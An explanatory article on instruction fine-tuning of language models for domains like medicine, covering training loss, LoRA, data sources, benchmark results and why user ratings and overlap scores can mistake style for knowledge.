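# Instruction fine-tuning of language models for specialised domains: what it changes and what it does not

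## How instruction fine-tuning works

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model further on requests paired with good answers. It follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns the patterns of a vast body of text, and it turns a model that continues text into one that responds to what a user asks. Google's FLAN and OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method standard in 2021 and 2022, and nearly every chat assistant since has gone through some version of it. The paired answers can come from any subject, so researchers and companies also use the method to adapt general models to medicine, law or finance. It is hard to tell from its answers whether a model adapted to medicine has learned medicine or has learned to answer like a doctor, and much of the difficulty comes from how the training works.

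### From continuing text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a drug name may take several. Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026) that the model predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the model's vocabulary.

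Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pre-training, the computer goes through a huge collection of documents and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report on fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, says the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Pre-training produces a base model.

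A base model may not answer a question, because it has learned to produce whatever text tends to come next. In ordinary documents, one question often follows another, as in an exam paper or a list on a help page. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, notes that clean examples of someone following an instruction are rare on the internet, so people who use a base model have to think about what a document containing their answer would look like.

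In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked three base models for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a full course load. Llama 3.1 replied with another question, about how Clara could decide what steps to take. Gemma 3 produced a note saying that good ideas might earn partial credit, the kind of text that would come next on an exam sheet. Qwen3 wrote a line about enticing donors. Instruction-tuned models can fail in the opposite way. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence to complete, the models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

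The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less sharp than the names suggest, because developers now include question-and-answer material in pre-training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, says that pre-training included such material, along with the special token that later separates the speakers in a chat, and that this gave the model some chat ability before any fine-tuning. Comparing a base model of this kind with its instruction-tuned version will therefore understate what training on prompts and answers can do.

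### One training example

Suppose a trainer wants a model to answer questions about drug interactions. The prompt is "My patient takes warfarin and has a headache. Can she have ibuprofen?" The answer is "Suggest paracetamol instead, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin."

The model processes a single sequence of tokens, so software joins the prompt and answer with a chat template. In the format used by Meta's Llama 3 models, the text opens with a marker for the start of the document. The user's turn follows, with a header made of the word "user" between two markers, then the question about ibuprofen and an end-of-turn marker. The answer is formatted the same way, except that its header contains the word "assistant". Each marker is a special token that ordinary prose does not contain.

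When a user types a question after training, the software supplies everything up to and including the assistant's header, and the model continues from there. An instruction-tuned model is still continuing a document, but the document now has a format in which an answer nearly always comes next.

Templates differ between developers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists those of five models, including Llama's headers, Mistral's bracketed tags and a DeepSeek format that writes "User" and "Assistant" in plain text, and warns that the wrong role markers can corrupt the output. Some templates also add text that nobody typed. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the software for the Dream models adds a default opening message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. A badly chosen template can therefore make a model look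 worse than it is, which matters when researchers compare a specialised model with the model it came from.

### The loss

Training needs a number that says how far the model is from producing the example answer. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives the standard one:

loss = − Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the token actually in the example, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The pre-training loss is the same, except that its sum runs over every token. Practitioners call leaving out the prompt "masking" it. The model still receives the prompt as context, but it is not trained to predict the prompt's tokens.

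In this simplified example, each of the first three words of the warfarin answer, "Suggest paracetamol instead", is a single token. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| paracetamol | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| instead | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The three losses sum to 2.53, and their mean, which trainers usually watch, is 0.84. A token that the model predicts with certainty has zero loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training program then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch of examples. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so "paracetamol" gets the strongest push, at 0.8, and "instead" the weakest, at 0.2. If training raises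 the probability of "paracetamol" from 0.2 to 0.6, its loss falls to 0.51 and the mean to 0.48.

The formula treats every word in the example answer the same way and has no term for whether the answer is true. "Suggest" is a choice of style that could have been "Offer" or "Recommend", while "paracetamol" is medical content, yet the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If the model put most of its probability on "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, the loss would penalise it. If a careless author had written "aspirin", which also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, training would push the model towards "aspirin" just as hard. A falling loss therefore shows that the model matches the examples more closely, but not whether it has learned their facts or their phrasing.

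Trainers normally compute the loss on the token that ends the assistant's turn as well as on the rest of the response, which is how a model learns to stop. Cheng and colleagues let base models and their released instruction-tuned versions write up to 4,000 tokens on four kinds of task. Base models reached the limit in at most 4.3% of attempts, compared with at most about 0.1% for instruction-tuned models.

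Masking the prompt is a convention whose value is open to dispute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. However, Shi found that scoring the prompt as well as the response often helped, especially when long prompts had short answers or when there were few training examples, and attributed the benefit to less overfitting.

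Zeng and Huang (2026) report a near-controlled comparison in *StatLLaMA*, for which they built a statistics specialist from Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. Two of their training runs differed only in the masking. Without masking, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6% on school mathematics problems and fell from 40.1% to 36.8% on a general science test, while the score on 287 statistics questions changed by one question. There was only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be noise, but they suggest that a setting few readers would notice can shift a general benchmark score by a few points.

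### Changing all the weights, or a few

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory, because the training program must store several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, gets around this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. Where the original matrix is W, LoRA uses

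W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

in which B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the "rank"), and α is a fixed scaling number. For a matrix of m rows and n columns, as *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes, the number of trainable weights drops from m × n to r × (m + n). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

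B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. The adapter can then change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096. After training, the developer can add the product to W and use the model as normal, or keep the adapter separate so that one server can hold both a medical and a legal adapter for the same frozen model.

Results conflict somewhat on whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, in both continued pre-training and instruction tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. Thinking Machines found no gap on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the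 model's layers and each method used its own best learning rate (the size of the steps in training). LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a study that used one rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage, which may explain some of the older gap. In both accounts, LoRA falls behind when the dataset is very large.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models trained with LoRA stay closer to their pre-trained knowledge and shift their token probabilities less than fully fine-tuned models do. Finding little forgetting in a specialist model trained with LoRA therefore does not show that full fine-tuning on the same data would be equally harmless.

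### Where the pairs come from

The oldest source of instruction data is existing datasets. Language researchers had spent years collecting material for translation, summarisation and question answering, and a simple template could turn each item into an instruction with an answer. This produces a great many examples with little effort. According to Shi, Flan V2 holds over a million question-answer pairs. But the answers tend to be short and stiff because nobody wrote them for a person to read.

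Experts can write instruction-response pairs by hand or correct drafts. Both are slow and expensive, so the resulting datasets are small, though a small dataset may be enough. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used about a thousand carefully chosen examples and proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's ability. Logs of real conversations are also valuable because they contain the questions people actually ask, but Zeng and Huang point out that privacy rules limit their use, which is a serious problem in medicine.

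The fourth source is a stronger model, which writes the answers and often the questions too. Zeng and Huang used Google's Gemini to produce 1,207 worked statistics problems and 1,054 multi-turn conversations, and mixed them at various stages with dictionary definitions, questions from a statistics forum and general chat data. They list redundancy and a uniform style among the usual defects of machine-written pairs. A small model trained on a large model's answers may also pick up the large model's phrasing, reasoning habits and mistakes together, so a better score doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

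Training on more pairs does not reliably produce a better model. In one experiment that Türkoğlu describes, 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a public instruction collection. However, chat and knowledge scores did not rise and fall together, so which model did better depended on the test.

### The neighbouring methods

Three other techniques adapt models to specialised fields, and published specialists often mix them with instruction fine-tuning.

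| Method | What the developer supplies | What it does | Weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | Prompts with written answers | Makes each token of the answer more probable | Yes |
| Continued pre-training | Plain documents from the field | Makes every token of the documents more probable | Yes |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one judged better | Shifts probability towards the better answer | Yes |
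| Retrieval | A searchable store of documents | Puts relevant passages in the prompt | Usually no |

Continued pre-training uses far more data than instruction fine-tuning. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) used 7.3 million documents, or about 9.5 billion tokens, for German medicine. No instruction dataset for a specialised medical model is close to that size. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights on 34,293 examples, and each run took an hour and a half on two processors.

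Preference training comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the second model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, and the loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer, relative to that copy, rises faster than that of the rejected answer. Unlike instruction fine-tuning, both methods train the model on rejected answers as well as preferred ones.

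Both stages use far less computation than pre-training. For OpenAI's largest InstructGPT models, Türkoğlu reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. The supervised stage used about 0.13% as much computation as pre-training. This small share makes it less likely that the supervised stage taught the model a whole body of new facts, though it doesn't prove that little changed.

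Retrieval stores knowledge outside the model's weights. In an early test that Türkoğlu recounts, a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of 2016's world leaders but only 4% of 2018's. The researchers could change its answers by swapping the copy, with no retraining. Worked examples in the prompt can also change a model's answers without retraining. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning* found that showing a model two highly relevant reasoning examples alongside a medical question helped more than fine-tuning on such examples, and that doing both worked best.

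### Recipes for a specialist

A developer building a medical or legal model can start from a base model or from one that already follows instructions. A base model first gets continued pre-training on documents from the field, then instruction fine-tuning and perhaps preference training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes these as successive stages, with continued pre-training as the foundation. Starting from a model that already follows instructions saves the work of teaching it to converse, but further training on the field can damage what the original developer trained into it.

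Zeng and Huang fine-tuned both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-weight model, and got much better results from the instruction-tuned one. The base model's statistics score stayed at roughly 26% whatever sequence of training stages they used, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The instruction-tuned version scored 37.6% before their fine-tuning and at best 41.5% after it, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 64.4% to 53.6%.

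The gain in statistics amounts to 11 questions out of 287, which could be due to chance. The comparison of starting points was also uneven. The continued pre-training used fewer than 7,500 extracts from academic papers plus a list of definitions, and the team's own instruction stage used 115,000 pairs, while Meta's programme was far larger. The experiment does show that a small team can't easily reproduce a large developer's post-training and is probably better off starting from a model that already has it.

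Many developers now combine the routes. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) ran continued pre-training directly on instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models. Doll and colleagues did the same with eight Qwen models, then merged the weights of each result with those of the original to keep the ability to follow instructions. Larger medical systems use more stages. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) has an intermediate round of training on medical data, then supervised fine-tuning on expert and synthetic examples, then reinforcement learning. *Sage-Med* (2026) uses three supervised stages before reinforcement learning, and reports that most of the improvement after the first, general instruction stage came from the later targeted ones.

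All of these are loosely called "fine-tuned medical models". If one of them beats its starting model on a medical exam, the improvement could come from the documents, the pairs, the rewards or the merging, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. General models have the same problem. A released instruction-tuned model has usually had preference training or reinforcement learning after its supervised stage, so the gap between it and its base model reflects the combined effect of all these stages. To isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning, an experiment has to vary only the training on pairs and hold everything else fixed. Few published specialist models come with such an experiment.

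### Four kinds of change

Training on instruction-response pairs can change the form of a model's answers, its knowledge, its skill or its behaviour. A single benchmark score can mix several of these changes, so researchers need to specify which kind they have found, even in a well-controlled experiment.

Form covers an answer's length, layout and tone, whether it addresses the question, and where it stops. Fine-tuning changes form most easily, and this change is also the easiest to mistake for another, such as a gain in knowledge. Zeng and Huang, for instance, told each model to reply with only the letter of the right option, and a program searched the output for that letter. A base model that produced the right answer in another format could score as badly as one with no knowledge of statistics. Training it on the format alone would then raise its score and look like an improvement in statistics.

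Knowledge means facts that the model can produce from its weights, such as the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin. Doll and colleagues found evidence that it can change separately from form when they tested their German medical models at 18 points during training. In head-to-head comparisons by an AI judge, the models' free-text answers reached 90% of their eventual improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. Helpfulness and clarity levelled off early, while factual accuracy was still rising at the end, so a doctor trying one of these models halfway through training would have found that it sounded more expert than it was. However, only six models gave usable curves on both measures, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The models were also trained by continued pre-training followed by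 merging, not by instruction fine-tuning.

Skill is the ability to use facts, such as calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function or following a chain of reasoning through a contract. A model can have every fact it needs and still make a mistake partway through a calculation. It can also have a skill but not show it until it is prompted or fine-tuned in the right way, so a better score after training doesn't prove that the ability is new.

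Conduct covers how a model responds to a request, apart from the quality of its answer. It includes whether the model refuses, admits that it is unsure, flatters the user, or warns of a danger that nobody asked about. Training pairs can change conduct without mentioning it. For example, training a model on ten thousand medical questions, each with an immediate and confident answer, can also teach it not to say when it doesn't know.

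## User ratings and tests of instruction following

The best-supported claim about instruction fine-tuning is that it makes models do what users ask. Researchers test this by having people or other models compare answers, and by using a program to check whether a model followed its instructions. Fine-tuned models do well on both kinds of test. These tests are much weaker evidence that a model knows more than it did before, and anyone who judges a medical or legal model by reading its answers relies on the same kind of evidence.

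### The early experiments

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested whether a model fine-tuned to follow instructions for some tasks would also follow them for tasks left out of its fine-tuning. They started with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, and sorted 62 existing language datasets into twelve groups by type of task. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They fine-tuned several copies of the model, leaving out a whole group each time, and tested each copy on the group left out. For the copy tested on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out paraphrase examples because the two tasks are so similar.

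The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. On 10 datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. Fine-tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each), or 0.01% of the number used to pre-train LaMDA-PT.

FLAN improved most on tasks that people would naturally phrase as an instruction, such as translation or answering a question. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution, most of which amount to finishing a sentence. A base model is already trained to finish sentences, so the instructions added little. Wei and colleagues also checked whether training on many tasks would have helped without instructions. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs and another with only the dataset's name before each input, and both did substantially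 worse than FLAN on unseen tasks.

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion weights on unseen tasks but hurt models of 8 billion and below. They suggested that the small models had used up their capacity on the training tasks. That threshold doesn't seem to hold for newer models, probably because small models now get far more pre-training. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned base models of 7 and 8 billion weights on 122,806 pairs and found no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

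OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT in 2022 by human preference. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to get an SFT-only model. The contractors then ranked competing answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written few-shot prompt higher, the SFT-only model higher again, and the RLHF models highest. A good prompt therefore achieved part of the gain from SFT without any training. Labellers preferred the largest RLHF model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time and to the carefully prompted GPT-3 about 71% of the time. They even preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

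LIMA, from Meta and university researchers in 2023, used no RLHF and only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights and had people compare its answers with those of commercial systems on 300 prompts. Raters judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons. The result was still strong for so few examples, and it was the team's main evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

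### Instructions that a program can check

Human ratings are slow and vary from person to person. IFEval, now the standard test of instruction following, avoids raters by using instructions that a short program can check. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes it as covering requirements such as output format, keywords and length. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026) gives its size as 541 prompts containing 834 instructions. Researchers can measure the share of instructions that a model follows or the share of prompts where it follows all of them. They can score either measure strictly or loosely, where loose scoring allows slips such as an unwanted opening line.

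Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain why a patient on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen, in under 60 words and using the word "bleeding" twice. The scoring program counts the words and the uses of "bleeding". An answer that meets both conditions gets full marks even if it recommends aspirin as a substitute, which also raises the patient's risk of bleeding.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared several methods of selecting a small, high-quality subset of the training pairs. Training on the subsets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset consistently gave the best IFEval scores. A thousand good examples, the number used in LIMA, may be enough to teach a model to answer like an assistant, but learning to obey a wide range of specific constraints seems to require examples of many different constraints.

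Models with high IFEval scores can also become less reliable when the prompts are varied. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on versions of the same prompts that were rephrased, had distractions added or had their constraints changed. The best open model fell from 92.1% on the original test to 71.0% on a measure of consistent success across ten versions, and the weakest model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. A user's good result on one prompt is therefore weaker evidence about the next prompt than the headline score would suggest.

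### What each training stage adds

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models after every training stage and published their scores, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million prompts, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

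| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar checkable instructions) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
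| PopQA (short factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |

After SFT alone, both models score close to their final level on IFEval. IFBench works the same way but uses instructions that the developers didn't train towards, and both SFT models follow fewer than a third of them. The SFT data included 136,833 prompts for precise instruction following, so the models probably learned the kinds of constraint they were trained on and only partly learned to follow constraints in general. Reinforcement learning can raise IFBench scores further. In the 32-billion-weight version that reasons at length before answering, the score rose from 37 after SFT to 68.1 after extended reinforcement learning.

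The AI judge's preferences changed most at the DPO stage, where the smaller model's AlpacaEval score doubled while its MMLU score rose by two points. Its PopQA score rose by about four points, then fell below its SFT level after reinforcement learning. If people prefer a finished chat model to its base model, preference training may be much of the reason.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the base models with a different set-up, so it is hard to say exactly what SFT added to the models' knowledge. As a rough guide, the smaller model averaged 67.6 across the four MMLU subject groups as a base model and 67.1 after SFT, while the larger one averaged 77.1 and then 79.0. Differences that small could come from the set-up alone. The comparison is also complicated because the base models had already been trained on instruction data late in pre-training, and Olmo 3 Instruct started its SFT from a model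 that had been through a separate SFT stage for reasoning.

Trial runs on the older OLMo 2 model show the effect of supervised data more clearly. The team fine-tuned it on a general mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the run with one kind of data added. The table below compares two of those runs with the models that Alajrami and colleagues tested before and after SFT, and with the supervised stage described in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released model.

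| Model | Supervised data added | Test | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Precise instructions | IFEval | 61.7 | 74.1 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Precise instructions | MMLU | 50.0 | 51.4 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Real user chats | AlpacaEval | 5.8 | 19.2 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Real user chats | IFEval | 61.7 | 59.7 | Ettinger and colleagues |
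| OLMo 2 | Real user chats | MMLU | 50.0 | 51.9 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All 122,806 pairs | MMLU | 74.3 | 74.3 | Alajrami and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All 122,806 pairs | MMLU | 65.8 | 65.8 | Alajrami and colleagues |
| EngGPT2 | Whole SFT stage | MMLU-Pro | 50.4 | 50.7 | *EngGPT2* |
| EngGPT2 | Whole SFT stage | MMLU-Redux | 66.8 | 73.2 | *EngGPT2* |

Training on supervised data can shift an instruction-following score by twelve points while barely changing scores on knowledge tests. The exception is EngGPT2, which gained 6.4 points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but only 0.3 points on the harder MMLU-Pro from the same training. The larger gain may therefore reflect how the model formats its answers as much as what it knows.

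The user-chat run suggests that "doing what users ask" involves more than one ability. Training on real chats more than tripled the judge's preference score but made the model slightly worse at obeying explicit constraints. Adding precise-instruction data raised OLMo 2's score on school mathematics problems from 30.1 to 42.2, while adding mathematics data raised it only to 39.7. Practice with formats and word limits is unlikely to teach arithmetic, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems and had been losing marks for how it answered.

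*O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French study of domain adaptation, took a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and fine-tuned it on training pairs generated from documents in the target field. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose, and its accuracy on 570 MMLU questions per language did not fall. MMLU accuracy fell whenever the training included continued pre-training.

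### The imitation objection

By early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers. The team behind one such model, Vicuna, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built similar models to test whether high ratings like this meant that a model was nearly as capable as ChatGPT.

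"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

However, scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, fell after the training. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model dropped from 20 to 15, and the 7-billion-weight model dropped from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't help on any of the benchmarks, but a larger base model did.

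The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time. The model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the question was how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

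A rater could easily miss this, because checking technical claims takes expertise or half an hour with a textbook, while seeing that an answer is fluent, organised and on topic takes a few seconds. In ordinary life these qualities accompany accuracy often enough that people treat them as a sign of it. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, but many of the remaining prompts still required knowledge the workers probably lacked.

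Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't fix the problem, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Ettinger and colleagues found that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their preferences becomes wordier. To counter this, the team limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in their chat data to 100 tokens. That lowered some benchmark scores, but when team members tried the models themselves, they almost always preferred the one that gave shorter answers.

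The objection is weak where it relies on the test of knowledge, Natural Questions, which counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer of a few words. A model that has just been trained to reply in conversational paragraphs can have the knowledge to answer correctly and still score zero. Gudibande and colleagues themselves attribute the drop to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The same doubt applies to their other experiment, in which training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions raised the larger model's score from 20 to 27. They took this as a sign that imitation works for narrow tasks, which may be right, but the training also gave the model practice in producing answers of the right length. Natural Questions scores therefore can't cleanly separate a change in knowledge from a change in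 format, whether they fall or rise.

Later work supports the core of the objection. The MMLU scores in the table above hardly moved for Qwen, Llama or OLMo 2, and multiple-choice tests depend much less on the length of an answer. The size of the base model also still matters far more than the later training stages. After SFT, the larger Olmo 3 model scores about 12 points higher on MMLU than the smaller one, while DPO and reinforcement learning together add about two. *How2Everything* (2026), which scores models on writing step-by-step procedures, found a similar pattern in a small OLMo 2 model. Its score rose from 1.59 at the end of main pre-training to 6.39 after a final stage on selected data, then slipped to 5.96 after all post-training. These scores are all very low, so they are weak evidence.

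Fine-tuning can change more than style. Adding mathematics examples to OLMo 2's training mix raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 6.6 to 14.2. EngGPT2's score on a mathematics olympiad qualifier rose from 47 to 53 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised data aimed at a skill can improve performance on it, either by teaching the skill or by getting the model to use a skill it already has. Neither result is much evidence about factual knowledge.

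A weaker model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers may learn to make up facts if those answers contain facts it can't recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Stick to What You Know*, using a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights. They took 3,468 prompts with human-written answers, tested whether the base model could reliably recall each claim in the answers, and removed the claims it couldn't. Then they asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the biographies against Wikipedia.

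| | Original answers | Answers limited to what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that Wikipedia supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |

The second model had learned when not to answer, rather than anything new about these people, and it gave half as many true facts as a result. So SFT can make a model more truthful by changing its behaviour. A crowd worker comparing a confident biography with a refusal might still choose the biography, even though nearly two-thirds of the claims in such biographies were unsupported.

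### Writing discharge advice

Doctors spend a lot of time writing the instructions that hospitals give patients when they go home. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to write these instructions, using 28,673 real discharge summaries paired with the instructions doctors had written. For one copy, every training example opened with a 21-word prompt to act as a doctor and write discharge instructions. For the other, every example opened with a 587-word prompt on structure, tone and what to include, such as the reason for admission, changes in medication and warning signs. Each copy was tested with the same prompt it was trained on.

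The team compared the output with what doctors had written for 3,621 other patients. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word runs in the output also occur in the doctor's text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two have in common, and BERTScore uses another language model to estimate how close they are in meaning. Two physicians also rated the safety of 40 pairs of outputs. The last column shows five models that the team tested on 200 cases without fine-tuning them.

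| Measure | Generic instructions | Detailed instructions | Untuned models, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.81 | 21.24 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.59 | 26.52 | 11.4 to 13.9 |
| BERTScore | 78.92 | 87.05 | 80.2 to 81.8 |
| Rated safe | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 | not rated |
| Rated safe with minor changes | 3 of 40 | 22 of 40 | not rated |
| Rated unsafe | 34 of 40 | 2 of 40 | not rated |

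Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions make fine-tuning much more effective, but they may have compared a training run that worked with one that failed. As the last column shows, the model trained with generic instructions did worse than every untuned model on all three text measures. It also put "###" heading marks in every output, although the doctors' texts never contained them. Fine-tuning usually fixes format first, so a model that still writes "###" every time after training on 28,673 plain-text examples has probably learned very little from them.

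Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The detailed model's score for shared two-word runs (45.84) is higher than its score for shared single words (42.72), which shouldn't be possible, since any shared pair contains two shared words. The overall gain in BLEU-4 is about 20 points, but the gain in each hospital department is less than one point. The improvement may well be real, but its size is hard to trust.

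Even perfect overlap scores would be little evidence that the advice is good for the patient. If a model changes "stop taking atenolol 100 mg daily" to "keep taking atenolol 100 mg daily", five of the six words still match, but the patient gets the opposite advice. The detailed model made nearly this error in the study. A doctor had replaced a patient's atenolol with metoprolol, a similar heart drug. The model's text mentioned the metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, so the patient could have taken both. In another case, its text for a patient with vertigo included a Valium prescription that was not in the doctor's instructions.

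Using doctors' texts as the standard has a deeper problem. As the team notes, doctors in a hurry may leave out important information or write in a way that patients can't follow. A model that copied such texts perfectly would get a perfect score but be just as hard to understand. To find out whether the advice meets patients' needs, researchers would have to ask patients to read it and explain what they are going to do, or check whether they take the right pills at home. The team did neither and calls for patient-centred assessment in future work.

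### What raters are in a position to judge

The physicians' ratings are the best evidence in the discharge study, because the physicians had each patient's summary and could check for missing or invented advice. But only one physician rated each case, and although the team concealed which model had written each text, the "###" marks could have revealed it.

Ordinary users are good judges of an answer's form, including its relevance and tone, because these are visible on the page. Their preference for instruction-tuned models is strong evidence that the training works. Truth is harder to judge, because the rater needs time, expertise and something to check the answer against. Competence is harder still, because one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good, so judging it takes many questions with known answers. The final 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 chat model scores 85.6 on IFEval,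 a test of instruction following, but without web access it answered 3.3% of a set of short factual questions correctly. With web search, it answered 79.2% correctly.

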